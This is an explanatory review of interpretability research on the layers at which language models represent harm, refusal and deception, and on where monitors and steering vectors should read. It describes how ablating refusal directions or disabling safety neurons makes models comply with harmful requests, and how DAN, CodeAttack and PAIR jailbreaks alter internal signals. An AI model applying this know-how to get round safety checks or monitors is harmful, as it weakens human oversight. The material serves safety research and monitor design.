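# Early-layer safety signals in language models and where to place monitors and steering vectors

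## What does it mean to find a safety signal at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adjusts a set of internal vectors. Researchers can often recover information from these vectors, such as whether a review is favourable. A safety signal is recoverable information that bears on safety, such as whether a request is dangerous, whether the model is about to refuse or whether an answer is deceptive.

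The layer matters for two safety tools. A monitor flags unsafe cases by reading a model's text or its internal vectors, and if it reads the vectors, engineers must choose which layer to read from. They must also choose a layer for a steering vector, which they add to the internal vectors during a run to change the model's behaviour. Some researchers have found signs of harm very early in the network. But "the signal is at layer 8" can mean at least three different things, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

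### One prompt through the network

The prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. The model first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. At this point, the vector for "kill" is the same whether the next words are "a Python process" or "a noisy neighbour".

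From here on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this picture. In the notation of Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, $x_\ell(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$. Each layer makes two additions:

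$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) = x_\ell(t) + a_\ell(t), \qquad x_{\ell+1}(t) = x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) + m_\ell(t).$$

The attention update $a_\ell(t)$ brings in information from token $t$ and the tokens before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) update $m_\ell(t)$ transforms the vector at token $t$ alone. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions. So only attention can make the vector at "process" depend on the word "kill". And since attention doesn't use later tokens, the vector at "kill" contains nothing about Python at any layer.

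The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation. A few models also compute the two updates side by side instead of one after the other; *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives GPT-J as a case. Chaining the equations together gives

$$x_\ell(t) = x_0(t) + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1}\big(a_k(t) + m_k(t)\big).$$

The vector entering layer 8 is therefore the original token vector plus sixteen updates. Whatever layer 2 added is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a later update has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

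### Depth and token position

Raw layer numbers are not comparable across models with different numbers of layers, so researchers convert them to relative depth. Weng and colleagues use $\ell/(L-1)$, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Layer 8 is then at 0.26 in a model with 32 layers, 0.17 in one with 48 and 0.53 in one with 16. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead divides by $L$ and takes the vector after the layer has acted. Differences like these can shift a reported depth by a few hundredths. Relative depth allows only a rough comparison, because two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth.

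A layer holds one vector per token, so researchers must also choose a token position. The most common choice is the last token of the prompt, where attention can use information from every earlier token and the model computes its first output token. "Last token" can refer to several positions. Sadeghi and Becker feed in plain text and read the vector at its end. Chat models normally wrap a request in template tokens that mark whose turn it is, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, read at the template tokens that follow the request. Weng and colleagues read just before the first visible token of the answer, which in a reasoning model can come after long written reasoning.

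Other experimenters combine many tokens into one score. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare the last token with a plain average and a trained weighted average. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also takes the highest average over any window of 16 tokens. Suppose a detector gives "kill" a score of 4 and the other seven tokens of the example prompt a score of 0. The last-token score is then 0, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 4, all from the same vectors at the same layer. The difference matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studies cases where the evidence is at earlier tokens and a last-token detector misses it.

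There are other reasons not to compare such results directly. A maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, because each extra token is another chance of a stray high score. A detector fitted at the last token may also work poorly at other positions, since, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, the vectors there have different averages and spread. During the answer, a detector can also pick up refusal from words the model has already produced, such as "I'm sorry". It can do this at a very shallow layer, which doesn't show the depth at which the refusal arose.

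### Tools for reading a layer

The standard instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that experimenters fit to the vectors of a model whose weights they leave alone. They run the model on labelled prompts, save the vectors at one layer, and find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that the score

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b$$

is high for harmful prompts, say, and low for harmless ones. They repeat this at every layer and plot performance against depth.

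A probe has to be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it. With several thousand dimensions and only a few hundred prompts, a linear probe can usually separate the fitting examples under any labelling, even a random one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe checking for this by fitting a second probe to random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. An out-of-distribution test is more demanding because its prompts were collected or written differently from the training data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be linearly decoded, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

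A probe's weights pick out a direction, a line in the space of internal vectors along which a property such as harmfulness varies. There is a simpler way to get one. Average the vectors of the positive examples $D_+$, average those of the negative examples $D_-$, and subtract:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} x_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} x_\ell(p).$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. The score of a new prompt is its projection $r_\ell^\top x$. The formula involves no fitting beyond the two averages, and it ignores how widely the examples scatter within each group. Sadeghi and Becker connect it to the classical discriminant through the family

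$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} r_\ell,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups and $I$ the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns away from axes on which the groups are noisy. If the averages differ by $(2, 1)$ and the variances within each group are 4 and 0.25, the difference of means points mostly along the first axis, while the discriminant, $(0.5, 4)$, points almost entirely along the second. The difference of means describes how the groups differ on average. The discriminant is better at telling individual prompts apart.

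Most researchers grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5 and three harmless ones score 1, 0 and −1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is useful for comparing layers whose scores have different scales. But a deployed monitor needs a fixed alarm threshold, and a probe can rank new cases well while the old threshold raises far too many alarms.

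Some tools need no labels for the signal. The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate vector, as though the network ended at that layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\phi(x_\ell),$$

with $\phi$ the model's final normalisation. The result is a ranking of output tokens, in which an experimenter might see "Sorry" climb from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues caution that intermediate vectors may have a different format from the one the output matrix expects. The method can therefore miss information in early layers that a probe would find there.

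A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary, $x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, with nearly all the coefficients $z_i$ at zero. Training usually minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature. People name a feature by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is large, so the names are interpretations.

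### Tools for changing a layer

All the methods so far leave the model's run unchanged, so they can only show what information the vectors contain. To find out what the model does with that information, experimenters intervene in the run.

In activation patching, researchers replace an internal vector with the one from another prompt and let the rest of the run continue. For the running example, one could save the layer-8 vector at the final token of "How do I kill a noisy neighbour?", insert it at the same place in the Python prompt, and see whether the model becomes more inclined to refuse. The update equations imply two limits. The patched vector contains everything that earlier layers added, so an effect at layer 8 does not show that layer 8 produced the signal. If the patch has no effect, later layers may have retrieved the original information again from the other tokens.

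Ablation removes something instead. To erase a direction with unit vector $\hat r$, one subtracts the component of $x$ along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

Arditi and colleagues ablate a direction at every layer and every token at once. This can show that the direction matters, but not where in the network it matters. Sparse autoencoder features can be ablated in a similar way, by subtracting $\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$ for a chosen set $S$. Barez and colleagues warn that when behaviour doesn't change after an ablation, the model may still have relied on the information, since it can hold redundant copies or reach the same answer by another route.

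Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often a difference-of-means direction and sometimes a probe's weights. If the output changes, that shows that later layers respond to $v$. But steering can also produce activations that no ordinary prompt does, so its success is weaker evidence about how the model works without steering.

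### Readable, used, written

A signal is readable at layer 8 if a probe can recover it there. It is used from layer 8 if later computation depends on it. It is written at layer 8 if that layer adds it to the residual stream in a form that changes the output.

A probe can read a safety signal at a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a network has two-dimensional vectors, and at some layer every harmful prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and every harmless one gives $(-1, 0)$. Suppose also that the rest of the network uses only the second coordinate, refusing when it exceeds 0.5. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ scores an AUROC of 1.0, but the network complies with every request because the second coordinate is always 0. Erasing the first coordinate doesn't change this, and neither does patching the whole vector from a harmful prompt into a harmless run.

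The same toy network also shows how patching can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses the effect of patching a single direction instead of the whole vector. Suppose the direction is the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The harmful and harmless vectors differ by $(2, 0)$, whose component along $v$ is $(1, 1)$. Adding that to the harmless vector gives $(0, 1)$, and the network now refuses. This happens because the patch moves variation from a coordinate that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally zero, but an experimenter could mistake it for proof that the network relies on a harm signal along $v$. Patching the whole vector as a comparison would expose the mistake.

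A linear probe can also miss a signal that the model uses. Suppose a layer represents harmful prompts as $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ and harmless ones as $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, with the two points in each class equally likely. Every linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, but the model could still refuse correctly every time by using an MLP to multiply the coordinates. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recommends asking both what information is present and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, test both in one experiment by ablating sets of sparse autoencoder features and measuring how much the probe's score changes and how often the model's answer flips.

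Writing calls for a comparison of the stream before and after an update. Weng and colleagues supply a measure for refusal. They take a set $\mathcal R$ of tokens typical of refusals and a set $\mathcal C$ typical of compliance, and use the logit lens to compute how strongly a vector $h$ favours refusing:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r \in \mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c \in \mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)},$$

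where $z_r(h)$ is the logit of token $r$. What the MLP at layer $\ell$ writes is the change across its update, $\text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}})$, and attention has a matching formula. They then subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, because an update that raises the score on every prompt is not responding to harm. If an MLP lifts the score by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, it writes 2.5 units of harm-selective refusal. Since the measure goes through the logit lens, it can overlook an early layer that prepares a refusal in some format the output matrix does not yet pick up.

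### Four signals and their labels

Most research on where safety signals sit concerns harm, refusal, deception or sentiment. What a probe finds depends on how somebody labelled the examples.

For harm, the label applies to the prompt and usually comes from its dataset. Arditi and colleagues take harmful instructions from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Such collections can also differ in topic and phrasing, so a probe could learn a lexical shortcut, classifying prompts by certain words when the label is meant to depend on meaning. A probe that reacts to "kill" would correctly flag many harmful prompts but wrongly flag the Python question.

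Refusal is a property of the reply. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", while Weng and colleagues use token scores from before any reply exists. Harm and refusal are easy to confuse in experiments because a well-behaved model refuses most harmful requests and few others. Arditi and colleagues, for example, compute what they call the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Separating the two signals requires prompts where only one is present, such as successful jailbreaks and harmless questions that the model refuses.

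Deception is harder to label because nobody can look up what a model intended, so researchers generally create it by instruction. Bajwa and Poesio give the assistant the same true statement as its reply after a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) describing either an honest or a deceptive assistant. They cut the statement's last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and they read only the reply's tokens because the system prompt reveals the label. Tiwari and colleagues instruct a model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. Bajwa and Poesio also use role-play tests, in which a character has a reason to lie. The honest and deceptive replies in these tests differ in wording, so a probe may be reacting to their content rather than to deception. None of these labels shows that a model deceived anyone on its own initiative.

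Sentiment has the most straightforward labels. Sadeghi and Becker use 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews and take their readings after the first 120 words of each. The label describes the text the model is given, and the tone of what the model writes next may differ. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* using toxicity, which is closely related to negative sentiment. When a harassment report quotes an abusive message, the model may represent the abuse while continuing the report with a neutral word such as "removed".

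## Do signs of harm appear in the early layers?

A probe can usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones within the first few layers of a network. Researchers disagree about what this means for safety. Some have concluded that a model's safety depends mainly on its early layers, others that the middle layers are crucial, and one group that the lower layers do not identify harmful content at all. These researchers used different methods, and many of their results are compatible given what each method measures.

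### Probing for harm

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to tell malicious questions from ordinary ones in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) and an MLP with 100 hidden units to the last token's vector at each layer. The malicious questions came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. At the embedding, before any layer had acted, both classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after layer 0 and passed 95% within a few more layers.

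A harder test used three classes: ordinary prompts, plainly malicious prompts and jailbreaks. Random guessing would be 33% accurate. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model from Meta, the linear classifier reached 85% accuracy after layer 0 and 98% after layer 2. In the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy rose more slowly, from 72% after layer 0 to 97% after layer 5. In both models, accuracy reached at least 97% about 6% of the way through the layers.

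Mistral-7B looks like an exception, but only for the linear classifier, which got 39% after layer 0 while the small MLP got 98%. So the information was there, but the model may arrange it in a non-linear way at that depth. Or the SVM's default settings may be the cause, because they penalise large weights, which puts the classifier at a disadvantage when a layer's vectors are small.

The classifiers did about equally well on base models, which have had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish harmful requests during pre-training, and that safety training later connects this distinction to refusal. The classifiers could detect harm in the early layers, but when Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they got meaningless tokens. Words with a positive or negative tone typically appeared around layers 16 to 24.

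The poor score at the embedding does not prove that their classifiers cannot overfit, although they treat this control as proof. In the chat format, the last token belongs to the template, so its embedding is the same for every prompt and gives a classifier nothing to overfit. The scores fit this explanation, since the linear classifier got exactly 31.3% on all ten models in the three-way test, as it would if it gave every prompt the same answer. Layer 0 is the first point at which attention can bring the words of the request to that position. Weng and colleagues likewise find, across 36 model checkpoints, that early attention exposes harmfulness.

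The two kinds of prompt also came from different writers, so word choice alone might be enough to tell them apart. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the early cues reflect anything more than wording.

### Removing layers and disabling neurons

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from four chat models to find out which layers the models rely on to refuse harmful prompts. When a shortened model complied with a harmful prompt, the missing layers were most often 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Almost none of the later layers seemed to be involved in refusal. The researchers' defence, layer-specific editing, retrains the early layers they identified and a few middle ones so that the last layers favour refusal.

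The search method may have biased the result toward early layers. For each prompt, the search started from layer 1 and stopped at the first removal that produced a harmful answer. If it moved from the front of the network to the back, it would often have stopped before reaching a later run of layers that also mattered. Removing a layer is also a blunt test, because it takes away everything the layer does.

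A year later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, worked at a much finer scale. They define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix. Its importance for a prompt $x$ is the size of the change in its layer's output when they set the neuron to zero:

$$I_N(x) = \big\lVert h_i^{\setminus N}(x) - h_i(x) \big\rVert_2,$$

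where $h_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ and $h_i^{\setminus N}(x)$ the output without neuron $N$. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on every prompt in a set of harmful ones. Harmless prompts play no part in this definition, so a neuron that matters for all text would qualify too.

They therefore checked what the neurons do by disabling them. Disabling about 0.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's neurons raised its average attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts it complied with, from 4.2% to 87.2%. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The model's average score on two general tests, MMLU (knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), fell from 36.5 to 34.8. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B, whose attack success rate rose from 19.0% to 82.8%, and Mistral-7B, whose rate rose from 36.7% to 86.5%.

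Researchers disabled safety neurons cumulatively, layer by layer, to find out where the important ones are. When they started from the first layer, safety had almost completely broken down after 10 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and after 16 in Llama-3-8B. When they started from the last layer, the breakdown became apparent only once nearly all the safety neurons were disabled. Refusal therefore depended more on the early safety neurons than on the later ones.

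This is better evidence of dependence on early layers than the layer removals, but it doesn't show that the layers involved are very early. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write of "the first several layers", but all three models have 32 layers, and in Llama-3-8B the phrase covers half of them, which would include many that other researchers call the middle.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many parameters as the MLPs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising a threat depends mostly on understanding the request. If so, the damaged model might comply because it no longer understands what the user is asking for. Its small losses on MMLU and GSM8K are evidence against a general failure of comprehension, but a narrower failure is still possible.

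### The case for the middle layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) places the crucial layers in a small contiguous block in the middle of the network. Its method has two stages, which Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in detail and try to repeat in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*

The first stage uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and takes the last token's vector at every layer. It compares vectors by their cosine similarity,

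$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One curve shows the similarity of two random harmless prompts at each layer, and a second curve shows the similarity of a harmless prompt and a harmful one. In the first few layers the curves run together. Then a gap opens and widens, and later it levels off. The usual interpretation is that the model treats both kinds of prompt identically at first and begins to distinguish them where the gap opens.

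The second stage looks for the exact edges of the block. It uses 731 harmless questions that, like the Python question, a model may refuse because they sound dangerous. The experimenters multiply all the parameters in a candidate block by a constant and count the refusals, then extend the candidate one layer at a time. With a constant above 1, adding a layer that belongs to the block should raise the count and adding one that doesn't should lower it, so the peak marks the block's upper edge.

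*Safety Layers* also reports that freezing the block of middle layers during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) helps a model keep its safety. This makes the middle layers useful to protect, but it doesn't show that the early layers are irrelevant.

Li, Su and colleagues closely reproduced the first stage. Using the original harmful prompts and nine new sets on four models, they found the same three phases at closely matching depths. They could not reproduce the second stage. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Across three sets of harmless questions, refusal counts peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3-8B, depending partly on the questions. A single block of safety layers should have produced one peak in the same place each time.

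### Are the safety neurons stable?

Li, Su and colleagues ran a similar check on the safety neurons. They identified the neurons ten times in each model, each time with a different set of 200 harmful prompts, and divided the number of neurons found all ten times by the number found at least once. This overlap was 0.62 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.58 in Llama-3-8B, 0.57 in Mistral-7B and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they removed neurons that were also important for ordinary instructions.

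These numbers understate how similar the sets are, because a neuron counts as shared only if it appears in all ten. Suppose each set has 100 neurons, with 90 common to all ten sets and 10 found in no other set. The ten sets then contain 190 distinct neurons, so the overlap is 90/190, or 0.47. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 0.16 is possible when about two thirds of each set is common to all ten.

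Even so, the choice of prompts matters. Nine of the ten sets came from one larger collection and the tenth from another. In Llama-3-8B, with the ordinary-instruction neurons removed, adding the tenth set last cut the overlap by 23.7%, while adding one of the other nine last cut it by only 3.3%. The fall in overlap from around 0.6 to below 0.2 also makes the name "safety neuron" questionable, because many of the neurons found in every set are important for harmless prompts too. The definition allows this.

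Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a safety region that is independent of the dataset. They suggest that the parts of the model involved in safety may be spread out and vary with the input, or that other neurons may take over when some are frozen. Their test concerns weights, so it doesn't affect the probing results.

### Why a probe and a cosine curve can disagree

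In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. They repeated the cosine analysis on three models, comparing malicious prompts with each other, with ordinary prompts and with harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They saw no real difference between the three comparisons in the shallow layers, which they class as "non-security layers". They conclude that these layers do not identify malicious content.

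But they also fitted probes on 100 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and the probes were highly accurate across the layers. The probes and the cosine curves therefore give opposite impressions of the lower layers.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a harmful prompt have the vector $(10, 0.5)$ and a harmless one $(10, -0.5)$. Their cosine similarity is

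$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot (-0.5)}{10^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{99.75}{100.25} \approx 0.995.$$

On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, this cosine is hard to tell from 1, the value for identical vectors. But a probe can separate the two classes by checking only whether the second coordinate is positive. If each coordinate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is five standard deviations from the average of either class, and the probe makes a mistake about once in 3.5 million prompts. The cosine is close to 1 because the vectors share a large first coordinate, which the probe ignores.

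Differences unrelated to harm hide the signal further. If we add a third coordinate for the prompt's topic, equal to 3 for half of each class and −3 for the other half, the average similarity without noise is 0.918 for two harmless prompts and 0.913 for a harmless and a harmful one. Individual pairs range from 0.83 to 1.00, mostly because of topic. The two curves would look the same, but the probe would work exactly as well as before.

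So harm may still be detectable in the early layers even when cosine curves show no divergence there. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Their classifiers separated malicious from ordinary prompts in the lower layers, although the t-SNE plot did not.

The cosine curves still show where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts becomes large compared with everything else in the vector. This happens in the middle layers, where the gap opens. The change may well make the signal easier for later layers to use, but it doesn't mark the signal's first appearance.

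Probes, cosine curves and disabling parts of the network measure different things, so they can point to different layers and all be correct. Suppose layer 1 copies the words "kill" and "neighbour" to the last token, and layer 12 combines them into a large harm component that triggers a refusal. A probe might succeed at layer 1, because the words are there, while the cosine curves would separate at layer 12. Disabling either layer would stop the refusal, so a researcher who tested layers from the front would report layer 1, and one who started from the back would report layer 12.

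Results for Llama-2-7B-Chat vary by method. Linear probes reach 98% at layer 2, layer removal points to layers 4 to 6, and disabling safety neurons starting at the first layer destroys refusal over the first ten layers. These three results are reasonably consistent if harm becomes readable almost at once and refusal depends on what the next several layers do with it. The scaling test gives possible upper edges from layer 16 to layer 29, which is too unstable to add much.

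### What the layers respond to

A probe's accuracy doesn't show what kind of harm information a layer contains. To examine this, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, ran harmful requests from HarmBench through the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used sparse autoencoders to identify features that became active at four depths and listed representative ones.

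| Layer | Relative depth | Main focus | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Words and local cues | Spoofing, lying, spying |
| 7 | 0.23 | Concrete harmful scenarios | Hoaxes, crimes, making bombs or guns |
| 11 | 0.35 | Harmful intent and deception | Fraud, illicit requests, hiding evidence |
| 15 | 0.48 | Broad violations of safety policy | Illegal activities, abuse and hate, evasion |

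The progression is plausible and would help explain why early probes do so well on standard datasets, where recognizing certain words may be enough. But the categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. It isn't obvious why "crimes" counts as a concrete scenario at layer 7 while "illegal activities" counts as a policy violation at layer 15. The table also gives only a selection of the features, and it doesn't show whether the model uses them or whether they stay inactive on the Python question.

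Li, Song and colleagues also tested which layers affect behaviour. They scaled the attention and MLP of one layer up by a fixed proportion, then down by the same proportion, and each time counted the model's safe responses to harmful queries. The layer's sensitivity is the absolute difference between the two counts:

$$S_\ell = \big| C_{\ell,+} - C_{\ell,-} \big|.$$

They did this in 18 languages with 36,000 queries in all. Layer 8 stood out in many of the languages. Other peaks appeared in only a few, at layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean and at layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. An English-only experiment could therefore be misleading about where a multilingual model's safety is concentrated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern across five languages, where the safety neurons of any two typically overlapped by less than 30%.

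The sensitivity score can miss layers that affect refusals. Suppose a model normally gives 900 safe responses out of 1,000, but only 700 when a layer is scaled either up or down. The layer clearly affects refusals, but its score is 0 because scaling up and scaling down give the same count. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a layer doesn't affect refusals, though a high score is good evidence that it does.

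Li, Song and colleagues wanted to filter out fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety, and they argue that a filter should use several layers because each contains different information. Their filter combines the layer that matters most across languages with others chosen for each language. On three of four models, it led to fewer harmful responses after fine-tuning than the best single-layer filter. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose features are in the table. With the multi-layer filter, it gave 31.8% as many harmful responses as under random selection, compared with 31.5% with the single-layer filter.

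## At which layers does a model turn recognised harm into refusal?

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. It refuses only if the harm signal also changes the words it is about to produce. Most evidence places this change in the middle and late layers. Researchers disagree about how late it happens, partly because one popular measurement detects refusal only once it is close to being output words.

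### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in a wide range of open chat models. Ablating the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions show that refusal normally depends on the direction and that later computation responds to it.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* proposes a three-stage account based on this result. In the early and middle layers, the model computes whether a request calls for refusal. In the middle layers, it writes the outcome along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it to other tokens. The later layers then produce refusal text in response. Arditi and colleagues mainly tested the second stage, and left open how the signal arises and how it is turned into text.

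The phrase "the refusal direction" is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because the request is too vague. The directions differ, although the safety-related ones are more similar to each other than to the rest. Still, steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that all the kinds share a core set of sparse autoencoder features, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

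### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. To distinguish harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

They took readings at two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing tokens. At each position they located one cluster of harmful requests the model refused and another of harmless requests it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the unusual cases fell closer to, both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless requests it refused.

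The vectors at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was still closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, a few template tokens later, the vectors grouped by behaviour, and the same request was closer to the harmless ones that the model accepted. So if a model wrongly refused "How do I kill a Python process?", the vector at the question mark should resemble that of a harmless question, but the vector at the end of the prompt should resemble that of a refused request. The model can attend to the full request at both positions, so missing text doesn't explain the difference.

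A difference of means taken at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and one taken at the end of the prompt gives a refusal direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But steering along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone are not evidence that the directions do different things.

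The researchers therefore designed a reply-inversion test. After the request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" normally sounds like a refusal, but here it means the request is harmless.

| Request | Without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
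| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The bomb request is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that making a bomb is harmless. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly". The direction appears to promote refusing words even where they give the wrong answer.

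This is good evidence that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, because "No" answers the question, which a real refusal would not do. The direction may be more closely tied to word choice than its name suggests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal either. In these cases the model still detected harm but did not refuse.

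### How the two directions diverge with depth

Those experiments separate harm from refusal by token position. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the same two directions through the layers, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between the directions peaks around layer 12 and then drops, and the directions are furthest apart from layer 20 to layer 28. One plausible reading is that the end of the prompt first receives a near-copy of the harm signal, which later layers turn into a separate refusal signal.

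In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with a modest rise at layers 13 to 19 and a sharper one at layer 28. Llama's peak in the middle layers is therefore not a general feature of chat models.

The curve also needs careful interpretation because Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the token position. The final token of a request varies from prompt to prompt, while the final template token is always the same, and this difference alone could lower the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine shows that the directions differ, but the evidence linking one to harm and the other to refusal comes from the mixed cases of Zhao, Huang and colleagues.

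Chua and colleagues looked at three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27 of the Llama model. DAN prompts, in which the user asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, activated neither. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, suppressed the harmfulness direction but activated the refusal direction.

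PAIR jailbreak prompts succeeded even though the refusal direction was active late in the network, so a high projection onto that direction in late layers doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. The projection may have been too small to cause a refusal, or the rest of the activation vector may have favoured answering strongly enough to outweigh it.

### Attention updates and MLP updates

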